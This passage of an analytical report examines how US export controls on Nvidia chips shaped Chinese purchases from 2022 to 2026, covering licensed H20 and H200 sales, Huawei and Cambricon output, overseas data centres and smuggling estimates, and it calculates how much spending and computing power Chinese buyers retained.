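Chinese companies did have some chips in reserve. Liu reports in *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia* that ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese company in 2025 and hoarded them because it feared a sudden American ban. This gives some support to Caijing's report of a large ByteDance stockpile, which the company had denied. Longport's figure of up to a million stockpiled H20s, worth more than $16 billion, is less credible because it matches the rush orders of early 2025,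 most of which Nvidia never delivered. Stockpiles could explain why companies bought fewer H20s than in the spring, but they can hardly explain a fall from $4.6 billion to about 1% of that.

### The RTX Pro 6000D

That summer Nvidia also had the RTX Pro 6000D (RTX 6000D in some reports) for Chinese buyers, a workstation card that complied with the American thresholds but could also run AI models. In September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing the card and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The *Financial Times* at first reported that the instruction covered all of Nvidia's AI chips but later removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

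Before the instruction, several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards, far fewer than the million H20s that three companies had wanted in the spring. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, reports that Chinese companies thought the card was too expensive for its performance. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that they were also waiting for Washington to allow something stronger. So the card would probably have sold modestly even without Beijing's instruction.

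A company that expects a looser limit puts off buying the best permitted chip while it waits for a better one. Sales therefore understate how willing it would be to use the permitted chip if it knew the limit would last, which is the opposite of the distortion stockpiling causes.

### The American terms for the H200

Washington loosened its limits, as the companies that waited had expected. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has 6.7 times the computing speed of the H20 and is not a special version for China. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing export applications for it case by case, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

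The US government also took a share of the money through a 25% tariff. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200, and under the arrangement the chips enter the United States, where the tariff applies, before going to China. If Nvidia passed the full cost on to its customers, each dollar would buy 1 ÷ 1.25 = 80% as much computing power as it would without the tariff. How Nvidia and its customers split the cost is not public.

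The licences also limited quantities. Each approved company could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to Bloomberg's reporting in March 2026. The *Financial Times* later gave the limit as 100,000, but The Next Web found no record of a change. By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance:

10 companies × 75,000 chips = 750,000 chips

At 100,000 chips each, the total would be 1 million. Under either figure, these terms are closer to an output quota than the rules for the A800, H800 and original H20 were, because an approved buyer that had used up its allowance could not buy more H200s at any price.

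### From two million orders to $2.4 billion of sales

Around the start of 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for that year, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Two million H200s would match the computing speed of about 13 million H20s, nearly nine times the number of H20s Nvidia sold in total.

In January 2026 Chinese customs blocked the H200. About two weeks later, The Next Web reports, Beijing conditionally cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 of the chips between them. But Nvidia shipped no Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter ending in April, and it had still shipped none when the US Commerce Department's approvals became public in May.

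American officials blamed Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in May that the Chinese government was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry". The US government had promoted the sales, so it had an interest in that explanation, but anonymous sources later also told Reuters that Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong. He called the volume trivial, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

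Beijing then began to let in small batches. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply for a limited number of H200s to train models, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000.

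Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect domestic chipmakers. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a report that companies could ship the chips to Hong Kong and use them there. Engineers on the mainland could reach them over a network, so the restriction would have little effect on companies if Hong Kong had enough data centres. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that the city could not supply enough power. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling.

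Two of Reuters' sources said 600,000 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, awaiting shipment to the mainland. By then, several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, and small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive since Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. This was the first substantial sales figure Nvidia had given. She also said that it was no longer shipping the products.

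### How many chips Nvidia sold

Nvidia did not give a number of chips, but server prices allow a rough estimate. One of Reuters' sources said that sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was therefore about 2 million yuan ($280,000), or $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. This happens to match the price of an H800 server in 2023. Taking off the same 38% premium for the rest of the machine leaves about $25,000 per chip:

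$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000 chips

The estimate would be 120,000 chips at $20,000 each, or about 69,000 at $35,000. It relies on an unofficial price because the United States still barred H200 exports to China in October 2025. Nvidia's price to licensed customers could have been quite different.

The count is hard to reconcile with the stock in Hong Kong. At $25,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported selling. Kessler said in July that very few had reached the city, so almost all of them would also have had to arrive within four months.

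Perhaps most of the chips still belonged to Nvidia, which records a sale only on delivery. The 600,000 figure is not far below the 700,000 that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the start of the year, and some may be the same chips. Alternatively, Nvidia may have sold them to server makers elsewhere and not counted them as sales to China, or the two sources may have overestimated the stock. In any case, the 600,000 chips are not evidence of additional Nvidia sales or of computing power that Chinese companies were using.

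The figures for each stage show how much lower sales were than orders.

| H200s for China | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported orders for 2026 | more than 2 million |
| American limit for ten approved companies | 750,000 to 1 million |
| Nvidia's reported stock at the start of 2026 | 700,000 |
| Beijing's conditional clearance for three companies, early 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| Beijing's possible total approvals, reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
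| Estimated sales in the quarter to October 2026 | about 96,000 |

Beijing's import limit largely determined how many chips Nvidia could sell, because it was much tighter than the American limit or Nvidia's inventory. Even without it, those two constraints would have left more than half of the orders unfilled for some time.

The November halt may have a different cause. Kress did not explain it or say whether it was permanent. Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports, which would be reason enough to stop shipping, but Nvidia was also under pressure in Washington. On 22 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted to know who at the company had been aware of possible failures to comply with export rules, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. By then Nvidia's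 board had taken direct charge of export compliance. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Nvidia's outlook for the quarter to January 2027 includes no licensed Hopper sales to China. Its August outlook also assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, but the $2.4 billion of sales followed, so the new outlook does not rule out another small round of sales.

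### Why low sales are misleading here

Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026, and licensed sales to China were 2.2% of it. In 2023 China's share had been between 20% and 25%. Someone who took that range as the counterfactual would calculate a spending retention of about 10%:

2.2% ÷ 25% = 9%, and 2.2% ÷ 20% = 11%

This measure wrongly suggests that Chinese companies had become far less willing to accept the best permitted chip than they were in 2023, when they bought the H800. Some drop in interest would make sense, because the H200 was further behind Nvidia's newest chips than the H800 had been. But Chinese companies ordered 2 million H200s, and sellers expected them to pay three times the previous year's price.

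A company's purchases show its preferences only if it is free to buy. Chinese companies were mostly free to buy the A800 and H800, and the H20 until April 2025, although shortages and Beijing's encouragement to use Chinese chips had some effect. From mid-2025 the Chinese government decided how many chips came in, so sales reflected its policy more than companies' demand. The near-zero H20 sales and the first three quarters of H200 licensing therefore don't belong in an estimate of how readily companies switch to weaker chips.

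The same sales look less negligible when measured in computing power. At one H100-equivalent each, 96,000 H200s supply 43% as much computing speed as all the H20s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia ever sold. Chinese companies paid $2.4 billion for those H200s, while they and Nvidia's few other H20 buyers paid around $18 billion for the H20s. A government that allows sales of a much stronger chip in small numbers can loosen its limits on computing power considerably while hardly changing the seller's revenue.

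### How far to trust the orders

Orders are better evidence of what companies wanted, since a company can place one before either government approves the sale. But a buyer that expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for too much:

Chips ordered = chips wanted ÷ share the buyer expects to receive

A company that wants 10,000 chips and expects to receive a quarter of its order will ask for 40,000. If its rivals do the same, the shortage looks worse and everyone has a reason to order still more. The companies that ordered 2 million H200s would have known that supplies were tight and that either government might intervene, so they probably did not want that many.

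The clearest case of this problem is a later workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500. Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million by October 2026, including more than 3 million ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). At about $11,400 per card, 6 million would cost $68 billion, nearly three times what customers headquartered in China spent on all Nvidia products in fiscal 2025.

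Nvidia could not supply anything close to that. One source told Reuters that it could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027, and another said that partners might receive only 5% to 10% of what they had requested. If every buyer had foreseen this exactly and raised its order to match, the number of cards they really wanted would be:

6 million × 5% = 300,000

6 million × 10% = 600,000

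Real demand was $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion in that extreme case, and $68 billion if nobody exaggerated. It was probably somewhere in between, because buyers could not have known the share so precisely and some would have ordered before Nvidia gave its warning. This range is too wide to be of much use for calculating spending retention.

In early November Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* cited a Bloomberg report that customers would get only tens of thousands of cards, or about 1% of their orders, over the next few months. The earlier figure of 5% to 10% may be higher because it covers a longer period. Nvidia had told customers to expect samples in December and commercial deliveries from the first quarter of 2027.

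The orders are better evidence of the direction of demand. According to Kwon, the RTX Pro 5500 performs about as well as the RTX Pro 6000D, in which Chinese companies had shown little interest a year earlier. Since then, they had lost hope that Washington would allow much stronger chips in quantity, and computing power had remained scarce. They were now trying to buy millions of cards of a kind they had previously thought too expensive for their performance. Some were probably also using more Chinese chips and renting Nvidia hardware abroad. A November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

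Prices support the case that demand was strong, and they are harder for buyers to inflate than orders. Kwon reports that the RTX Pro 6000D doubled in price in China after Nvidia stopped making it. The tripled price of H200 servers fits the same pattern, but it is one person's account of asking prices. Prices in an unofficial market with few chips can also be high even if only a few buyers are desperate.

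On 13 October 2026 a company listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange disclosed a signed contract to buy 20,000 RTX Pro 5500s, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous count of orders. The cards would cost about $228 million at the reported price. The company warned investors that shortages and foreign technology rules could delay or reduce the delivery. Chinese regulators could also block the cards. The three large internet companies want them mainly to run finished models, and Beijing has told companies to use Chinese chips first for that work.

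## Domestic chips, overseas data centres and smuggling

Besides buying the A800, H800 and H20, Chinese companies that could not get the Nvidia chips they wanted could buy Chinese chips, use chips in data centres abroad or buy smuggled ones. By 2025 each of these three routes probably added more computing speed than the H20 did, so an estimate based only on permitted Nvidia chips misses most of what buyers obtained.

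### Huawei and Cambricon

SemiAnalysis's forecast that Huawei would sell about 550,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024 now looks too high. A later SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), put Huawei's total for 2024 at 507,000 AI chips, including some of the newer 910C. Epoch AI compared several analysts' figures and estimated about 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs. It counts each 910B as about 0.35 H100-equivalents, so lowering the number of 910Bs from 550,000 to 400,000 reduces their total computing power from about 190,000 H100-equivalents to 140,000.

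Epoch estimates that Huawei made about 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs in 2025. Because the 910C is much faster, Huawei's output measured by computing speed nearly tripled, from 180,000 H100-equivalents to 530,000. The US Commerce Department gave a far lower figure of 200,000 chips for 2025, which Epoch thinks may cover only chips made entirely in China.

Cambricon, a smaller Beijing chip designer, sold about 25,000 of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. At 0.26 H100-equivalents per chip, those sales come to about 6,500 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 29,000 in 2025. Epoch derived the sales counts largely from Cambricon's annual report, so they are more reliable than the Huawei figures. Bloomberg reported a target of 500,000 chips for 2026, which would be at least 130,000 H100-equivalents.

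The H20 ban probably helped Cambricon. ByteDance seems to have bought about 80% of Cambricon's AI chips in 2024, but four new large buyers appeared in 2025, and the chips' average price rose 26% in yuan. Even so, Cambricon's AI chip revenue grew by only about $770 million, which is equal to 7% of the $10.5 billion in H20 sales that Nvidia lost in the two quarters to July 2025.

Other Chinese chipmakers, including subsidiaries of Alibaba and Baidu, add about 160,000 H100-equivalents by ChinaTalk's figures, which are cumulative and not broken down by year.

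### Foreign parts and the memory shortage

Much of this "domestic" computing power came from abroad. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of Ascend processing silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which Patel and colleagues describe as a violation of export controls. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculates that this was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. A 910B contains one piece and a 910C two, so Epoch's totals for 2024 and 2025 would have required:

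600,000 + (2 × 650,000) = 1.9 million pieces

TSMC's silicon could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip from those two years with a million pieces left over, although SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made some of the chips.

Huawei also depended on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 7 million of these in the month between when the US announced a limit on HBM in December 2024 and when it enforced the limit. Buyers were rushing to beat a deadline, as they later did with the H20.

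By late 2025, memory limited Huawei's output more than processors did. Patel and colleagues expected total output to fall. They thought that SMIC could make enough silicon for over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese memory makers could supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000. Epoch AI instead estimates that output will nearly double to 1.5 million chips, partly because Huawei designed a chip that can use slower memory.

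| Ascend chips in 2026 | Number | Likely memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The last column shows Epoch's chip counts multiplied by each chip's computing speed, and its total matches Epoch's figure of 880,000. Chips with foreign memory account for about 43% of that total. The total is less than 4% of the computing power Epoch expects Nvidia to sell that year.

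The 950PR is a poor replacement for the H20 in generating text, the work the H20 did best. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* puts the 950PR's performance at 2.8 times the H20's. But Huawei designed the chip for reading prompts, and its memory bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with the H20's 4.0. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's, so H100-equivalents probably overstate what all Huawei's chips can do in practice. Patel and colleagues report that DeepSeek could not get acceptable performance from them.

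### Computing power abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips from foreign cloud companies and build their own data centres outside China. ChinaTalk estimated in early 2026 that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). This would make overseas data centres the largest single source of Chinese computing power, ahead of domestic chips at about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Projects in Southeast Asia contribute the most, and the largest uncertainty is a ByteDance cluster with Oracle in Malaysia.

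The figure is a guess based on partial evidence. ChinaTalk's analyst assigned ranges to known projects, then applied a multiplier to account for projects nobody has found. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese AI models need, reached the same total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents from all sources. But its author conceded that both estimates could be wrong. Matching totals also can't confirm how much of the computing power is abroad.

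No published series breaks down the overseas total by year. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers* cites a *Financial Times* report that training abroad rose steadily after the US restricted the H20 in April 2025. Counts of computers by country do not provide the yearly figures either. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found 15% of AI supercomputer performance in China and 75% in the United States, but noted that a system's location does not determine who uses it.

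Chinese companies can probably use distant data centres for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubted this because of the delay in sending data, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other, and Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud in the United States. China's restriction on sending large amounts of data abroad is a more serious obstacle, because it makes it harder to serve Chinese users from overseas. Companies could therefore use foreign data centres in place of barred chips for training and still need H20s at home.

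### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule restricting this route, and it took effect three days later. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The same applies to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits.

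Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP above 12 million, at one data centre or several linked ones. In H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 chips

The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 had a combined TPP of about 32 million, so a foreign data centre offering a Chinese company a cluster of that size would far exceed the limit. BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Data centres that already provide this much computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to further exports.

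The requirement exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media. This exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

Chinese companies bought all their A800s, H800s and H20s before this rule existed. Epoch says that renting foreign computing power was generally legal, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS now makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements. If companies lose much of this rented capacity in 2027, they may want more permitted chips than their past purchases suggest.

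### Estimates of smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged in late 2023 that smuggling was still relatively small. Published estimates for the next two years are much higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares them in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
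| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch's total for the two years is about 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its estimate for 2025 is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch counts more chips (280,000 against 216,000) and partly because it assumes a larger share of them were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation. No comparable estimate exists yet for 2026.

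The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch adapted part of the CNAS model. All three also depend on assumptions about how much smuggling has gone undetected. Public allegations total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of smuggling has been detected, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. All else equal, halving the assumed share would double the estimate.

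Trade statistics provide some separate support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The largest alleged smuggling case involves about 141,000 H100-equivalents for $2.5 billion. At that ratio, the $3.2 billion difference would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents. An amount of this size from one country would be consistent with Epoch's total, although trade records can also differ for reasons other than smuggling.

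The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, when American rules barred the H20. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The $10.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not deliver would have supplied about 138,000. The smuggled chips were worth about a tenth as much but had almost a third of the computing speed.

### How each route biases the estimate

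The table puts the available figures together in H100-equivalents. It omits overseas data centres because only a total for early 2026 is available.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted Nvidia chips | 155,000 | 144,000 | 71,000 | 96,000 |
| Huawei | no estimate | 180,000 | 530,000 | 880,000 (forecast) |
| Cambricon | no estimate | 6,500 | 29,000 | 130,000 (target) |
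| Smuggled chips, Epoch AI | relatively low | 159,000 | 480,000 | no estimate |

The 2023 figure for Nvidia includes A800s sold in late 2022, and the 2026 figure covers only the H200s sold in the quarter to October.

The best year for a worked example is 2024, because the H20 was legal throughout and estimates exist for most of the other routes. Suppose that Chinese companies would have obtained 1 million H100-equivalents that year without the American limits, a number invented to make the percentages easy to read. Suppose also that a quarter of the computing power ChinaTalk found abroad became available in 2024.

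| Routes counted | Total H100-equivalents | Compute retention |
|---|---|---|
| H20 only | 144,000 | 14% |
| Plus Huawei and Cambricon | 331,000 | 33% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 490,000 | 49% |
| Plus overseas data centres | 747,000 | 75% |

Counting only H20s would miss more than two thirds of the computing power obtained, even before adding overseas data centres. Without those data centres, the total would be 2.4 times the H20's contribution at the low ends of the ranges for Huawei and smuggling, and 5.6 times at the high ends. Some domestic and overseas computing would have existed without the limits, so the counterfactual has to include it too.

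For spending, the danger is counting too much of the domestic market as Nvidia's loss. At Epoch's central price, the 963,000 H20s sold in 2024 cost about $11.7 billion. If all of Huawei's chips sold for $17,000, the distributors' price for a 910B during that year's price contest, they and Cambricon's brought in about $7.8 billion. Treating all of that as money that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia gives a spending retention of:

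$11.7 billion ÷ ($11.7 billion + $7.8 billion) = 60%

If only half of it would have gone to Nvidia, the result is 75%. Ignoring domestic chips gives 100%, which is also wrong because some buyers surely would have preferred an H100. The calculation covers only losses to domestic chips. Large buyers probably paid less than the distributors' price, which would make the loss smaller.

Many domestic sales probably did not replace Nvidia's. State buyers were under pressure to choose Chinese chips, and other companies may have bought them in addition to all the Nvidia chips they could get. IFP argues that Huawei cannot meet domestic demand, so American chips would add to China's computing power rather than replace Chinese chips. IFP opposed the sales, but the memory shortage supports its argument. Beijing's later instructions make the 100% assumption even less suitable for 2026. Tom's Hardware reports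 that officials were pushing domestic suppliers to cover up to 80% of demand, which would reduce Nvidia's sales whatever Washington allowed.

Smuggling and overseas data centres complicate spending estimates in a different way, because buyers who used them paid for barred chips instead of switching to permitted ones. Epoch estimates that 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, worth about $4.8 billion at its central price for an H100 or H200. Much of this money probably reached Nvidia through sales recorded in other countries. Overseas purchases may also account for some of Nvidia's unexplained China revenue. An estimate based on H20 sales would make these buyers appear to have stopped spending, although they were still paying for Nvidia's best chips.

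Overseas data centres and smuggling are options only because companies outside China can buy chips that export limits bar from China. Domestic production also depended on foreign suppliers in 2024 and 2025, when Huawei could use silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Of the 880,000 H100-equivalents Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026, at most about 500,000 would come from chips without foreign memory.

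## How readily buyers switched: an estimate from the whole record

Chinese companies also used domestic chips, foreign data centres and smuggled hardware, but only Nvidia's permitted chips have prices and sales figures good enough for period-by-period estimates. The table shows how much Chinese buyers spent on those chips and how much computing power they got from them, each as a share of the estimated total without export limits. The estimates assume that China would have supplied 19% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue without the limits, roughly its earlier share, and they compare chips at their peak speeds.

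| Period | What the ceiling covered | Best permitted chip | Spending retention | Compute retention | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | Computing speed and interconnect together | A800, then H800 | 80–100% | 78–97% | Medium |
| November 2023 to January 2024 | Computing speed and density | H20, not yet available in volume | 20–26% | No estimate | Not a measure of demand |
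| February 2024 to January 2025 | Computing speed and density | H20 | 52–68% | 18–24% | Medium |
| Late January to April 2025 | Computing speed and density | H20 | 47–90% | 10–30% | Low |
| April 2025 to January 2026 | Memory bandwidth and interconnect as well | None, then H20 under licence | Near zero | Near zero | Not a measure of demand |
| August to October 2026 | Speeds above the H200's, plus limits on quantity | H200 under licence | 9–11% | No estimate | Not a measure of demand |

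The figures for the A800 and H800 come from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was 14% in fiscal 2024, or about $6.7 billion. The last quarter, when sales collapsed, contributed about $0.9 billion. In the other nine months, China accounted for about $5.7 billion of the $29.1 billion total, or 20%. That share is 80% of a 25% baseline and slightly above a 19% baseline.

Those buyers lost little peak computing speed. The $4.9 billion they spent on A800s and H800s would have bought 160,000 H100s at Epoch AI's average 2023 price of about $30,700. They got the equivalent of about 155,000 H100s, or 97% as much peak speed. If slower links between chips made training take 10% to 30% longer, they got more like 60% to 88% as much useful computing.

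Gregory Allen noted in testimony to the House science committee that Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion between October 2022 and October 2023. The A800 and H800 accounted for a little over half of that, and much of the rest was probably gaming cards and networking equipment, so using the full figure would overstate Chinese AI spending in this period.

The early 2025 estimate is much less certain. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April, 12% of its data-centre revenue. Adding the $2.5 billion it could not ship raises the share to 17%, but fear of a ban had inflated those orders. The comparison chip was also changing. At Epoch's 2025 prices, the H20 gave about 34% as much computing per dollar as an H100 or H200. At the prices and speeds in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a report for IFP, it gave only about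 22% as much as the average chip from the newer Blackwell generation.

The other three rows are poor evidence of what buyers wanted, because the H20 was barely on sale in late 2023 and the American and Chinese governments held back sales from April 2025.

### Why use China's share of Nvidia's revenue?

Holding China's share constant assumes that, without the limits, Chinese demand would have grown as fast as demand elsewhere during the AI boom. Nvidia's sales are a good proxy for the whole Chinese market before the limits, when the company had a 90% share of China's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

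The 19% baseline is China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in fiscal 2023. It may be too low, because the restrictions began partway through that year and Chinese demand was weak. The upper figure is the top of the historical range that Nvidia gave in 2023.

Adamson and colleagues use 26%, China's share of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming cards, before the limits. *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, from the data site Bullfincher, gives 27% for fiscal 2023, but that percentage leaves out sales to countries the site doesn't list. China's share of total revenue that year was 21%.

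Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in early 2025 that the export limits had cut China's percentage of Nvidia's revenue by about half, according to NBC DFW. That fits the 25% baseline, which would fall to about 13%. *Nvidia says America's trade war with China is hurting revenue* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his statement differently, as saying that China sales were half their level before the controls. This can't be right in dollars, because revenue billed to China rose from $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023 to $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025.

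Huang also spoke of a "$50 billion China market" on Nvidia's May 2025 earnings call, as Fierce Sensors reported. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that fiscal year was $193.7 billion, so $50 billion would be 26% of it, or 21% of the total if Nvidia had earned it on top of its other sales. The agreement with the historical share is only weak support, since Huang may have used that share to arrive at his figure. He was also arguing against the limits, which gave him a reason to make the lost market look large.

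### The 2024 calculation

The H20's first year on sale is the best test of a severe limit, because buyers could get the chip in volume for most of the year. Analysts and Epoch both put sales at about a million chips, equal to about 150,000 H100s in computing speed. The chips cost about $12 billion. At Epoch's average 2024 price of $28,200, the same money would have bought:

$12 billion ÷ $28,200 = about 425,000 H100s

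So each dollar spent on H20s bought 150,000 ÷ 425,000 = 35% as much computing speed as a dollar spent on H100s.

Epoch puts the H20 at 13% of Nvidia's computing revenue. Dividing this by the two baseline shares gives spending retention, and multiplying the result by 35% gives compute retention:

13% ÷ 25% = 52%, and 52% × 35% = 18%

13% ÷ 19% = 68%, and 68% × 35% = 24%

Chinese buyers therefore kept between half and two-thirds of their spending, but only about a fifth of their computing power.

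Working in chips instead of percentages gives the same answer. Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2025 was $102.3 billion, and 19% to 25% of it would have bought 690,000 to 910,000 H100s. Epoch estimates 1.09 million H20s for that year, equivalent to 163,000 H100s, or 18% to 24% of the number that money would have bought.

Prices are the weakest input. Epoch's average price covers the H200 as well as the H100, and Epoch raised it partly to allow for revenue from complete servers. Epoch also cites a report that Nvidia was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000 by late 2024. With the H100 at $23,000, the H20 would have given 28% as much computing per dollar as the H100. The extremes of Epoch's price ranges for the two chips put that ratio between 25% and 48%, which would put compute retention between 13% and 33%.

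The 13% share may also be slightly high for this purpose, because it is a share of computing revenue, while the baselines are shares of all data-centre revenue, including networking. Chinese data-centre spending, roughly estimated at $13 billion from Nvidia's billing figures, is 11% of the year's $115.2 billion in data-centre revenue. On that basis, spending retention would be 45% to 59%.

Memory bandwidth gives a completely different result:

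(4.0 ÷ 3.35) × ($28,200 ÷ $12,200) = 2.8

Each dollar spent on H20s bought 2.8 times as much memory bandwidth as a dollar spent on H100s. Even after cutting their spending by a third to a half, Chinese buyers got 1.4 to 1.9 times the memory bandwidth they would have had from H100s. If they would instead have bought H200s, which have faster memory, at the same price of $28,200, the ratio falls to between 1.0 and 1.3. The extra bandwidth mattered mainly to companies that generated text in small batches, some of which may have lost nothing.

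### How the answer changes with the counterfactual

China's share of Nvidia's revenue might have fallen even without the limits. Morningstar's *Nvidia* raised this possibility in 2023, because cloud companies in other developed markets were buying so quickly. Nvidia's *Segment Information* supports this, showing that revenue from customers headquartered in the United States grew by 146% in fiscal 2025, while revenue from customers headquartered outside the United States and China grew by 64%. If Chinese spending would have grown at the slower rate without the limits, assuming a constant share overstates how much Chinese buyers would have spent.

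If China had kept its 20% share through all of fiscal 2024, it would have spent $9.5 billion that year. Growth at that rate, 64%, would have raised its spending to $15.6 billion in fiscal 2025. The comparison group consists mostly of Taiwanese manufacturers, many of whose servers go to American companies, so growth in the rest of the world was probably below 64%.

The constant-share method could also understate what China would have bought. It takes a share of Nvidia's actual revenue, which assumes that chips sold to China would have come out of other customers' deliveries. Adamson and colleagues call this inelastic supply and distinguish it from elastic supply, where Nvidia makes more chips. If supply had been elastic, customers elsewhere would still have spent $89 billion in fiscal 2025, and a 25% share for China would have added $29.7 billion.

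A much more cautious counterfactual has no growth after October 2023, when China and the other restricted destinations were spending about $3.6 billion a quarter, or $14.5 billion a year.

| What China would have done in fiscal 2025 | Spending without the limit | Spending retention | Compute retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken 25%, with Nvidia making extra chips | $29.7 billion | 45% | 15% |
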